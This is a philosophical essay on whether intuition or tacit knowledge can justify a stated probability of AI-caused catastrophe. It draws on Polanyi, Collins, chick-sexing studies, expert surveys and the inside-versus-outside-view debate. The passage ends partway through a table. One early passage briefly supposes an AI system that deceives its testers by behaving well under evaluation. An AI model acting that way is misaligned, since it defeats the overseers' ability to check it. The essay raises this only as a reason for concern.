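# Whether tacit and unarticulable grounds can justify a probability of AI catastrophe

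## The question and the terms it needs

A person's p(doom) is their probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. Researchers, company heads and commentators publish such figures, but they differ on the exact outcome and time span. The practice reached a wide public in September 2026, when researchers at the AI company Anthropic warned openly of extinction. Scribner (2026) reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that questions about p(doom) began to rise. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, gave a figure above 10% "within the next decade". Shendruk (2026) dismissed that figure in *Stop trusting the extinction math* as "a hunch with a percent sign".

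Some forecasters say that their probability of AI catastrophe rests partly on intuition, on felt understanding, or on models they cannot fully put into words, and they don't think this makes it any worse. Whether they are right is a question for epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, and for psychologists who have tested when unexplained judgment turns out well.

Suppose a researcher has spent ten years on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. She says there is an 80% chance that AI will lead to permanent catastrophe by 2100. A colleague asks why. She answers that developers are racing one another, that nobody can reliably determine a large model's goals from its internal workings, and that a deceptive system would behave well under testing. The colleague finds these reasons sensible but says they support a probability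 of about 40%. She agrees that they do, taken alone. She says the rest of her estimate comes from having watched many proposed solutions fail, and from a sense, which she cannot spell out, of how the next ones will fail.

To raise the researcher's probability from 40% to 80%, her unspoken sense must multiply the odds of catastrophe by six, from 2:3 to 4:1. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the strength of each new piece of evidence, so her sense must be six times as likely to arise in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that is not, even after accounting for her stated reasons. A positive result from a medical test that catches 90% of cases and gives a false alarm in 15% of healthy people is equally strong evidence. This is fairly strong evidence, though far from proof, and the researcher is claiming it for something she cannot show to anyone. Her colleague has even less to go on, because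 he has only her word that she has the sense at all.

### Credence, grounds and calibration

The researcher's 80% is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.8 in an event considers it exactly as likely as drawing a red ball at random from an urn in which 80 of the 100 balls are red. The rules of probability require the researcher to assign 20% to the event not happening, but they require little else. Someone who assigns 8% to the event and 92% to the alternative follows them equally well.

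The two people differ in their grounds, meaning whatever a credence rests on, whether or not its holder can state it. Legible reasoning is reasoning stated fully enough for another person to check it step by step, and the researcher's three reasons are at least a start on it. If she had given the number without them, it would have been an unexplained estimate, a probability whose reasoning nobody else could reconstruct. Her remaining grounds may be tacit knowledge, which its holder uses but has not put into words, or cannot. They may also be a gloomy temperament or the opinions of her friends. Other people would have trouble telling these apart, and she may too.

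Someone can believe that people understand some things before they can put them into words without having a high p(doom). In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) says that a mathematician may sense a unifying principle before being able to formulate it, but he also calls it irresponsible to predict that AI will soon kill everyone.

A credence also differs from the holder's confidence in it. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked people at a Harvard book talk for the probability that AI will cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. They then asked how sure people were of their answer, on a scale whose lowest point was "pure guess". A person could choose both the band around 50% and "pure guess" without contradiction.

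Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80% of the things she calls 80% likely come true. Calibration can't be judged from a single forecast, and pooling opinions does not create it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The panel gave 18 of these risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues note that these values "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

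A credence should reflect everything its holder knows that bears on the matter, including what is hard to phrase. Philosophers call this the requirement of total evidence. Under this requirement, the researcher should count what she knows but cannot state.

If her ten years have taught her something, it bears on the question whether or not she can explain it, and reporting 40% would reflect only the part of her evidence that is easy to put into words. But the requirement also covers her knowledge that people misjudge, and that ten years among worried colleagues might produce the same feeling in a perfectly safe world. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's general point that the "all-things-considered" probability must account for how error-prone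 the risk assessment itself is. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are critics of such forecasts, argue that no model can estimate the probability that the model itself is wrong, so anyone who follows Bostrom's advice has to finish with a guess. This applies even to a forecaster who shows all her working, because she cannot derive that last adjustment.

### Justified, accurate, worth relying on

People who argue over the 80% estimate often confuse three questions: whether the researcher is justified in holding it, whether it is likely to be accurate, and whether anyone else should rely on it.

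Justification concerns whether she is entitled to hold the credence, given her situation. Philosophers disagree about what entitles her to it. Internalists consider only the believer's own mental states, while reliabilists consider whether the process behind the belief tends to produce true beliefs. Accuracy concerns how well the number fits the world. This is hard to define for a single event, since catastrophe will either happen or not and 80% is never exactly right. One can still say that 80% was more accurate than 8% if the event occurs, or ask how close a number is to what the best use of the available evidence would support. Reliance concerns whether other people should use her credence, given their own evidence and what they stand to lose.

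A judgment can be justified but wrong, as when a navigator trusts a good chart that has one misprint. Someone who picks a number by opening a book at random may match the best available estimate without being justified. A hiker who has seen that the bridge is out is both justified and correct, but a driver who has already met several hoaxers that day has little reason to believe her. People can also have good reason to trust a judgment that nobody can explain. If a harbour town's log shows that an old fisherman's storm predictions come true, the town may sensibly keep its boats in when he predicts a storm, even though neither he nor anyone else can say how he does it.

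Reliance on a probability also depends on what the listener means to do with it. AI as Normal Technology allows that a tipster who gives odds on the Kentucky Derby need not explain them, since the public can take the odds or leave them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasting AI catastrophe as an academic exercise, and they think the forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. They object to basing public policy on them, because they argue that a government that acts on a probability must be able to explain it. Shendruk makes the broader criticism that p(doom) is meaningless because nobody has measured or calculated it. If that were right, it would settle all three matters. But the lack of a calculation isn't enough to make a number meaningless, since the fisherman has not calculated anything either.

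Narayanan and Kapoor also make one claim about justification, which is that forecasters of AI catastrophe draw on no special knowledge that would make their hunches better than anyone else's. Their evidence is the written rationales from a large forecasting tournament, which they found to contain much the same speculation that ordinary people engage in. But they also grant that people have a limited ability to explain their intuitive reasoning. If so, a written rationale contains only the grounds a forecaster can put into words, and we would expect a thin one both from a forecaster who knows more than she can write and from one who has nothing more to offer. Given these rationales, forecasters still bear the burden of showing in some other way that they have further grounds.

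### Why a track record cannot settle it

For the fisherman, the harbour log does that work. Extinction forecasts have no such log.

Most risk estimates begin from a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new one is. An insurer, for example, sets a driver's premium by looking at similar drivers. The choice of class always involves judgment, and AI as Normal Technology describes a scale from coin tosses, through car accidents, to political events such as a country leaving the eurozone, where several classes are plausible and give different answers. Human extinction caused by AI lies beyond the far end of that scale. Proposed comparisons include the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.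 Even if some of them do, two careful people can choose different classes, get answers a hundredfold apart, and have no agreed way of deciding between them.

A probability can sometimes be justified for an event without precedent. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) recounts that in 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton had to estimate the chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. This had never happened, but physical theory could stand in for experience. Astronomers likewise estimate the chance of rare large asteroid strikes by extrapolating from thousands of small ones. The course of AI, however, depends on inventions nobody has made yet and on how governments and companies behave, and no comparably strong theory covers those.

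Later events can't correct the forecasters either. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) distinguish catastrophic risks, which strike about a tenth of humanity but leave room for recovery, from existential risks, which don't allow recovery. They point out that learning from existential failures is impossible by definition. This also skews how forecasts are scored. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. If humanity survives to 2100, the researcher's 80% scores 0.64 and a rival's 8% scores 0.0064. If humanity is extinct, nobody will be left to calculate the scores. Anyone able to compare forecasts of extinction will therefore find that the lower one scored better, whatever the true risk was.

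A track record on other questions might help. AI as Normal Technology offers a thought experiment about such records. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event. Forecaster G knows it too but never goes below 1%, so G reports a one-in-a-million risk as one in a hundred. To be 95% sure of seeing F outscore G, an examiner would need about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule and about a trillion under the Brier score. This matters for a dispute between 1% and one in a million, but much less for the researcher, because a few dozen questions would expose someone who habitually said 80% where 8% was right. However, the questions anyone could score, about elections or next year's AI models, may require a different skill from the one she claims.

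### The published figures

The best-known survey figure comes from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a survey of authors at leading AI venues by the research group AI Impacts. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) gives the distribution of answers to its most general question. A year before that survey, the Forecasting Research Institute held the tournament whose rationales Narayanan and Kapoor read. The tournament included both AI experts and superforecasters, who have training and proven skill in predicting things like geopolitical events. The institute now also runs a standing panel of experts, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's answers from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

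| Date | Who answered | Outcome | Median | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | AI experts | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | AI as Normal Technology |
| Late 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | AI as Normal Technology |
| 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no date given | 5% | Kauk |
| May–June 2026 | AI experts | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid | Forecasting Research Institute |

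The table does not show a trend because the outcomes differ. Humanity could survive the death of one person in ten, while disempowerment could be permanent even if nobody died. Time spans are even easier to misreport. Hubinger's "next decade", said in 2026, would naturally run to 2036, but Shendruk gives the deadline as 2030 a few lines after quoting it.

Individual answers also vary widely around the medians. In the 2023 survey the middle 90% of answers ran from 0 to 70%, and a minority of very high ones pulled the mean up to 16.2%. Among the tournament's AI experts, a quarter said 12% or more and a quarter said 0.25% or less. Wording has some effect. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that the 2023 survey used four versions of the extinction question, one of which produced a median of 10% and the others 5%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich,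 a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them came from a "doomer" perspective. Concern extends beyond AI researchers. In the survey of national security specialists that the Institute for Security and Technology published in September 2026, 40% saw at least a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe killing ten million people or more.

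Close agreement would not by itself be reassuring, because people can go on repeating a figure long after its grounds have been lost. In November 2026, Kauk put the general 2023 question, word for word, to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. But 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments.

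Exchanging reasons has done little to close the gaps between people's estimates. The tournament's participants spent months trying to persuade one another, with money offered for success, but its organisers reported that few changed their minds. Kestin and Soares saw more movement at Harvard, where the median answer among 89 attendees rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band after about an hour of talk and questions. The attendees had chosen to come, and they mainly heard the case for alarm, from Soares himself. The rise came mostly from people who knew the subject less well. Nine of the fifteen who had heard only "a little" about it raised their answers, while none of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs. Ten people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the tournament and the talk both suggest that people who already know the arguments barely change their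 numbers when they hear them again. They may have taken the arguments into account years ago, or their numbers may rest on something that was never in the arguments.

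## Kinds of tacit knowledge and which could support a forecast

The researcher who says 80% attributes the difference between that figure and 40% to a sense she cannot put into words. That sense could come from a confidential test result, or it could be more like a cyclist's feel for balance. Only some of the possibilities could support a forecast of AI catastrophe, so it matters which one applies to her.

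### Attending from the parts to the whole

Michael Polanyi, who made tacit knowledge a subject of study, opened *The Tacit Dimension* with the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that we can recognize a familiar face among a million others, yet usually can't say how. Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, points out that the remark leaves open whether the knower can't tell at the moment or can never tell.

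Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, explained such knowledge with the example of someone feeling their way in the dark with a stick. At first they notice the stick jerking against their palm. With practice they attend instead to what the tip is touching, although they still rely entirely on the jerks to feel it. In the same way, we rely on the details of a face while attending to the person. The details are hard to report because when we turn our attention to them, we stop perceiving the whole. For example, a pianist who starts watching his fingers may have to stop playing.

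If this is right, a researcher who reads a new alignment proposal and immediately thinks it is hopeless may be relying on dozens of its features without being able to list them. Polanyi likewise says in *Personal Knowledge* that scientists may be unable to tell what evidence their belief in a hypothesis rests on.

Polanyi did not think that knowledge was better for being tacit. In the same book he says that connoisseurship, the trained eye or palate of an expert, survives in science only where nobody has been able to replace it with measurement, which gives different observers the same answer. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) also says that we can partly replace tacit knowledge with explicit inference by attending to the details, as engineers do when they film a worker's movements to find out what a skill consists of.

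### Knowing how and knowing that

Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, distinguished knowing how to do something, such as ride a bicycle, from knowing that something is the case, such as that Paris is in France. Kremer, in *Ryle's "Intellectualist Legend" in Historical Context*, quotes the doctrine Ryle was attacking, that practical activity counts as intelligent only because the person silently considers propositions while doing it. Ryle replied that considering a proposition is itself something people do well or badly, so the doctrine would require another silent consideration behind it, and so on without end.

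A researcher who says "There is an 80% chance of catastrophe by 2100" has made an explicit claim, but her grounds for it could be tacit in either of Ryle's senses. She may know facts that she has never articulated. Or she may know how to judge, as a tea taster knows how to grade tea, and the 80% may be what her skill produces when she applies it to AI. Other people can examine the facts one by one once she has put them into words, but they can assess a skill only by its results.

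Thornton argues that anyone who appeals to tacit knowledge has trouble showing that it is both tacit and knowledge. Once a researcher says what she knows, it is no longer tacit, but if she can't say it, other people may doubt that she knows anything. This is less of a problem for a skill than for a hidden fact, because we can say what the skill is for and watch whether the person succeeds.

### Three reasons why knowledge goes untold

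The sociologist Harry Collins sorts tacit knowledge by what keeps people from putting it into words. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he calls it relational when there is no deep obstacle. The knower may be keeping a secret, or may not think to mention something because they don't realise the hearer lacks it. He calls the second case "mismatched saliences".

Somatic tacit knowledge is tacit because of the limits of the human body. Polanyi's formula for staying upright on a bicycle is to steer towards the side you are falling to, on a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of your speed divided by the angle of imbalance. Nobody can work this out fast enough to ride by it, though Collins suggests that a robot with faster reactions might.

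Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by living in that community. Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, gives the rules of a language as one example. Baking is another, because a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but only a member of the society can judge what counts as an acceptable loaf. He thinks people could in principle spell out relational and somatic knowledge, but he sees no way at present to spell out collective knowledge.

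*The TEA Set* (Collins 1974) describes how scientists learned to build the TEA laser, a new carbon dioxide laser that a laboratory in Quebec had built first. Collins visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to copy it. They could work from published articles and circuit diagrams, but nobody succeeded from written sources alone. In an interview (Fetz and Collins), he recalls that everyone whose laser worked had spent time with someone else whose laser worked, while the rest had built something that looked like a laser but did nothing.

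In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins explains that part of the trouble was the lead from a large capacitor to the top electrode, which had to be short because a long one had too much inductance. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long. Someone who had visited a working laser would copy its metal frame, which held the capacitor close to the electrode. In the early days, neither the visitors nor their hosts necessarily knew that the lead's length mattered.

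Thornton doubts that this was knowledge, because the builders were copying something that happened to be right, not responding to the length of the lead. His doubt is more serious in a field that has no test, such as whether a laser works, to separate good habits from bad ones.

Collins later concluded that much of what the laser builders knew was relational. Once physicists understood the inductance problem, they could explain it in a sentence, but until then this knowledge had looked and felt just like the other kinds. In his view, all three kinds feel alike to the people who have them and usually occur together, which is probably why nobody had separated them before. The researcher's feeling that her grounds can't be put into words is therefore poor evidence that they can't be. They may be relational knowledge that she doesn't yet know how to state.

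### The chick sexers

Philosophers often illustrate tacit skill with people who sex day-old chicks. Egg producers want to remove the males early, but the outward signs of sex take weeks to appear, so professional sexers look for about half a second at a pinhead-sized bead inside the chick's vent. They sort around a thousand chicks an hour and get more than 98% right. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) quotes one who said of a difficult bird, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel".

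Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tested how much of this skill they could write down. They watched Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the important area in each of 18 pictures. Inside his circles they found a simple difference: the male bead bulges outwards, while the female bead is flat or hollow. They then asked 36 students and academics with no experience to sort the same pictures, telling them that half showed males. Half of the group then spent about a minute with an instruction sheet showing where to look and describing males as round like a ball or a watermelon, and females as flattish or pointed like an upside-down pine tree. All 36 sorted the pictures again in a new order, and five professionals sorted them too.

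| Who sorted the pictures | Correct | Correct, weighted by how common each type of chick is |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after reading the sheet | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professional sexers | 72% | 84.1% |

This gain did not come from taking a second look, since the novices without the sheet fell from 59% to 54%. The novices who read the sheet also began to make the professionals' mistakes. Across the 18 pictures, the correlation between their accuracy and the professionals' rose from 0.21 to 0.82, which suggests that both groups were now using much the same cue.

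The novices could not have done the job in a hatchery. The pictures came from a collection of rare and difficult types, and the professionals disliked working from them because they were used to live birds that they could press and turn. After two to six years, spent partly on learning the rarest types, the professionals reported a best accuracy on the job of about 99.4%. Written instructions also can't teach someone how to handle the birds. Still, the tacit part of the skill was largely knowing where to look and what shape to look for.

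Horsey argues that judgments that seem to arrive all at once, such as a fluent reader's recognition of a word, typically rest on separate cues that the person can't observe in themselves. If he is right, an outsider who studies an expert's judgments may find cues that the expert can't find by introspection.

### What the researcher's sense could be

First, her grounds may be relational. She may have signed a confidentiality agreement with an AI company that prevents her from mentioning a result she could state in one line. More likely, she leaves things out unintentionally because, after ten years, she has forgotten which of her observations other people have never made.

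Her factor of six could come from many small observations. Ten of them, each 1.2 times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in a safe one, give a combined factor of about 6.2, and few people would mention evidence that weak in conversation. But the factors can be multiplied this way only if the observations are independent. If ten proposals failed for the same reason, the tenth failure adds little to the first. Neither she nor anyone else can check for this kind of double counting until she lists her observations.

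Grounds like these can support a p(doom) as well as other evidence, because they are ordinary evidence that nobody has written down. For the same reason, someone who says "I can't explain it" has reason to keep trying. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, says that scientists overcome mismatched saliences by watching each other work. If the colleague worked beside her for a few months and still said 40%, that would count against the idea that her grounds were just things she hadn't told him.

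Her sense of how the next proposals will fail sounds more like chick sexing. It fits awkwardly into Collins's scheme, since it is intellectual and belongs to one person, but it is a familiar kind of pattern recognition, and here she does have past cases. Someone could study her as Biederman and Shiffrar studied Carlson, by giving her old proposals she had never seen, asking her to mark the step where each one breaks, and looking for what the marked steps have in common.

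The test would have to include proposals that worked, because if 95 out of 100 alignment proposals fail, someone who says "this will fail" every time is right 95% of the time with no skill. A chick sexer who called every chick male would be right only about half the time, and the hatchery would soon notice.

Even if she is good at recognizing bad proposals, that skill would only partly support her 80% forecast. She must also judge whether anyone will find a good proposal, whether companies will build dangerous systems without one, and whether the damage would be permanent. Watching proposals fail has taught her something about the first question but very little about the other two.

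Pattern recognition can also mislead when a case is unusual. Experienced birdwatchers often identify a distant bird by its overall look, which they call its "jizz". Horsey describes a crowd that gathered to see a wading bird whose jizz nobody recognised. When it landed nearby, it turned out to be a very common species that had lost its tail.

Her sense might instead be collective. People who work together for years come to share a feeling for which problems are hard and which answers aren't serious, and newcomers pick it up much as they would a local accent. This may be knowledge, but groups pass on mistakes the same way.

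Agreement within such a group is also weaker evidence than it seems. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, argues that Collins's evidence for collective knowledge shows only that people interact. A hundred researchers with the same grim feeling may have influenced one another, as Turner's view implies, or may all be drawing on one shared store of knowledge, as Collins's implies. In either case, they don't provide a hundred independent judgments.

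Finally, she might claim to sense directly that the arrival of superintelligent AI, taken as a whole, will end in catastrophe. To learn this from experience, she would need cases that do not exist. Polanyi describes an experiment in which Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. People soon showed signs of expecting a shock at the right syllables, though they could not say which syllables those were. They could learn to make this forecast only because the shocks were repeated.

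Polanyi would object that discovery always goes beyond past cases. He thinks that a scientist begins with a "vague and subtle intimation" of an order in nature that nobody has seen, and that she can do so through the same powers of integration by which we recognise a face. This is the best defence of a tacit judgment about something unprecedented, but it works better for research than for forecasting. A scientist's hunch determines what she tries next, and wrong hunches mostly waste her time, whereas people would have to act on a forecast of extinction before anyone could find out whether it was wrong. Polanyi also claims only that scientific intuition has "a chance of guessing right", which is too weak to establish whether the researcher's hunch deserves a factor of six or a factor of two.

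### A skill that nobody has performed

Collins says that someone who can ride a bicycle knows how to ride one, whether or not they know how they do it. By this standard, people can have a skill they can't explain, as long as they can demonstrate it. Chick sexers did so every day. When they disagreed about a bird's sex, they cut it open to check, and one hatchery in the 1960s paid them a cent for each correct answer and charged them 35 cents for each mistake. Nobody has ever forecast whether a civilisation would survive superintelligent AI and then seen the outcome, so if p(doom) is the product of a skill, no one has yet demonstrated that skill.

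This doesn't prove that the researcher lacks it, since anyone who can do something could do it before they had a record of success. But she needs some reason to think she has it, and the strength of the feeling won't provide one if a worthless hunch would feel the same.

People have sometimes found such a reason before the main result came in. For about 20 years, physicists in Moscow had reported that sapphire crystals ring for an extraordinarily long time when struck, with a quality factor (a measure of how slowly the ringing dies away) as high as 400 million. Until 1999, nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 50 million. Collins followed a Glasgow group that was trying to repeat the measurement. Its members spent a week in Moscow, and then a Moscow physicist spent a week with them. After these visits the group had come to believe the Russians, though it still had not measured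 a high value itself.

The group's leader explained that the visitor would predict that a certain change to the apparatus would make things worse, and it did. The group kept trusting him through three more weeks of failure with a crystal he had left behind, and even after he wrote that it was not as good as he had told them. In June 1999, when he was back in Glasgow with another crystal, they measured more than 100 million.

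An alignment researcher could earn trust in this way by correctly predicting which experiments will give disappointing results. But the Moscow physicist's small predictions were about the same apparatus as his large claim, while hers would be about experiments on today's models. Her 80% estimate also depends on what companies and governments do between now and 2100.

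## What "inside view" meant and what it came to mean

In AI alignment, a researcher who can't fully explain her 80% probability of AI catastrophe can call it her inside view. The phrase comes from psychologists, who used it for a way of forecasting they thought usually goes wrong. Over the next three decades, people working on AI safety began using it for a kind of view they encouraged one another to have. How much the researcher is claiming depends on which meaning she intends.

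### The textbook that took eight years

In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman led a team writing a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year he asked the members to write down how long they would need to finish a draft, and their estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Kahneman recalls in *Beware the 'inside view'* that Fox said about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Fox also rated this team slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later, but by then the education ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody used the book.

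Fox's own estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's. He knew how the other teams had done, but he had not connected that to his estimate until Kahneman asked. An expert's overall feeling about a case can therefore leave out things the expert knows, which is a problem for anyone who trusts an unexplained estimate because the person giving it is knowledgeable.

In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Lovallo used the story to illustrate two ways of forecasting. People take the inside view when they forecast from the details of the case: the plan, the obstacles and how they imagine events unfolding. They take the outside view when they set most of those details aside and ask how a class of similar cases turned out.

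In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977, published as an article in 1979), Kahneman and Tversky had already called these the internal and external approaches. They coined "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to underestimate how long their projects will take, even when their earlier projects ran late. Part of their explanation is that several unlikely problems can together make a delay likely. A building is finished on time only if suppliers deliver, nobody strikes and the weather holds. If ten independent problems each have a 10% chance of delaying it, the chance of at least one delay is 65%, but a planner who considers them one at a time will dismiss each as unlikely.

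The same mistake can make p(doom) too low or too high. A company's plan for making AI safe has many steps that could fail, so someone absorbed in the plan may worry too little. A detailed story of how AI escapes control also has many steps, and someone absorbed in the story may worry too much.

Kahneman and Tversky wanted forecasters to adjust their intuitive estimates rather than discard them. Suppose an editor guesses that a novel will sell 12,000 copies, when such novels average 4,000. He thinks he could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky convert this to a score of 0.6 (2 × 0.8 − 1), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then keep 0.6 of the gap between his guess and the average, which gives a forecast of 8,800. If he could pick no better than chance, they would tell him to forecast 4,000 for every such novel.

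To correct her 80% in this way, the researcher would need an average for similar cases and a measure of how well her impressions predict outcomes, but she has neither. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that some problems are like this. In the 1970s, they described predicting when someone would find a cure for leukaemia as an "essentially unique" problem, and said that experts in such cases must rely on what they know about the case itself. But they expected those experts to be overconfident. When people gave ranges they were 98% sure contained some quantity, such as the distance between two cities, the true figure typically fell outside more than 25% of the time.

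### Which past cases AI belongs with

The economist Robin Hanson took the distinction to a futurist mailing list in October 2005. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (Hanson, 2005), he asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine how an innovation will come about and ignore how long similar ones took. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the best-known pessimists about AI, replied that no past cases were similar enough to give an outside view of when AI would arrive.

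Hanson proposed taking all predictions of events that the predictor called unprecedented and counting how many came true. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, asked why Hanson didn't use predictions by people whose names end in N. He argued that the textbook team's reference class had worked because it was obvious, whereas someone who looks for a class with an answer already in mind will find one that fits. Hanson replied that people are too ready to treat their problem as unique, and that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement.

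Hanson (2008), in *Outside View of Singularity*, tried to take an outside view of advanced AI by comparing its arrival with four earlier jumps in the rate of growth. He predicted that the next jump would shorten the economy's doubling time to between a week and a month. Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, called such arguments "reference class tennis". He set Hanson's reference class beside one from a user of the forum LessWrong, and added the one he would choose himself if he had to.

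| Who proposed the class | Past cases | What they suggest about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | The arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry | Much faster growth, with gains spread too widely for one AI to take over |
| Yudkowsky | The origin of life, and the change from evolution to human design | A change so large that forecasts of continuity look far too cautious |
| A LessWrong user | Beliefs that a new world is coming, good or bad | Nothing much, since supposedly none of these beliefs came true |

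Yudkowsky preferred to reason about causes. In his dialogue *The Outside View's Domain* (2008), one character points out that engineers landed on the Moon without earlier landings to learn from, by calculating in detail how their design would behave. The other replies that we trust engineers' calculations only because they have often succeeded before. The first admits that reasoning about poorly understood processes is much less certain, but says that two people who reason about causes can at least argue about the same thing, which people with different reference classes can't.

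Hanson (2008), in *Parsing The Parable*, answered that he had never said the outside view always wins. He added that uncertainty also makes causal models less useful, because the modeller has to decide which few factors to include. This is a serious difficulty for p(doom), which lacks a theory as strong as the one the Moon engineers used.

In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky (2008) said that his causal reasoning could support a conclusion such as "Things should speed up here", but not a figure for how much. He was writing about rates of progress, but the same problem applies to probabilities. Reasoning this imprecise might show that catastrophe is likely without distinguishing 60% from 80%, and a forecaster who says 80% must then be getting the extra precision from something else.

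### Kokotajlo's two lists

By 2021 people were using both terms much more broadly. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, had once urged people to take the outside view far more often, but in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) he asked them to stop using either term. He listed the things people did in the name of each, drawing on his memory of hundreds of conversations.

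His outside-view list begins with forecasting from a reference class, but it also includes extending a trend, deferring to a large group such as surveyed experts, doubting an idea because it sounds like science fiction, and even priors (starting probabilities) that come from raw intuition. The inside-view list includes "gears-level" models, which spell out how the parts of a system produce the result, along with subject expertise, deference to a few trusted people, and intuitions that come from imagining something in detail. One well-known model of when advanced AI will arrive is on both lists.

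Kokotajlo's main complaint is that people give these other methods the good reputation that reference classes earned. For example, someone says that the people around them are biased towards expecting AI soon, so "on the outside view" they will move their own estimate later. They chose the size of that adjustment by intuition and didn't consider biases in the other direction. Kokotajlo guesses that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involve a reference class, though his complaint doesn't depend on that figure.

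The experiments support him. In one that Yudkowsky describes, people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In another, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, which was also when they said they had finished similar work in the past. The people in both experiments were repeating a familiar task and could have checked their own record.

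No such experiment shows that a survey of experts beats a causal model of a new technology, or that ideas that sound like science fiction tend to be false. Surveys and suspicion of strange ideas may still be good guides, but they need separate evidence. Someone who gives AI catastrophe a 1% probability because it sounds far-fetched therefore can't cite the planning fallacy in support. The shopping and essay results don't refute the researcher's 80% either, because the people in them were optimistic about their own plans.

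Part of the lesson does carry over. Kahneman explained that his team could not foresee the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic crises that would delay their textbook. Anyone who forecasts by imagining how events will go, including the researcher, will likewise leave out what they fail to imagine. This is a reason for her to be less sure of her number, but she can't infer from it whether the number is too high or too low.

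Some readers of Kokotajlo's post wanted to keep the terms. One reviewer said that remembering to take the outside view had often made their judgments more accurate, and that misuse is a poor reason to give up a useful concept. The reviewer suggested that people consider being more specific and ask others what they mean. Kokotajlo called this sensible but stood by his stronger advice.

Another commenter thought that the methods on the outside list all look for patterns and those on the inside list all look at mechanisms, and didn't assume that either kind was better. This is a useful way to sort arguments, but it doesn't fit everything on the lists. Someone who adopts the opinion of a few trusted friends has not looked at a mechanism, and someone with a strong feeling about AI may not have either.

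### A view of one's own

Newcomers to AI safety in the early 2020s often heard that they should "form an inside view". In his 2022 post *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, Nanda describes how stressful he found this. By an inside view he means a clear model and argument that lead from reasonable beliefs to a conclusion without relying on other people's authority. He points out that forecasters instead use the term for human intuition, "which is terribly calibrated". So the term could refer to a carefully argued position or to a hunch that a forecaster would distrust.

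Nanda does not use "inside view" entirely consistently. His definition requires an argument, but other uses he discusses do not. He separates what he believes by his own lights from what he believes after taking other people's opinions into account, and says the former comes from his intuitions as well as his models. He also mentions that people sometimes use "inside view" for the good intuitions and taste that guide research.

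Separate names help distinguish the three main senses. Kokotajlo uses "independent impression" to mean what someone would think if they weren't deferring to anyone.

| Sense of "inside view" | The alternative | Must its holder be able to explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Case-based forecast | Forecasting from how similar cases turned out | No, a hunch about the case is enough |
| Explicit causal model | Extending a trend, drawing an analogy or taking someone's word | Yes |
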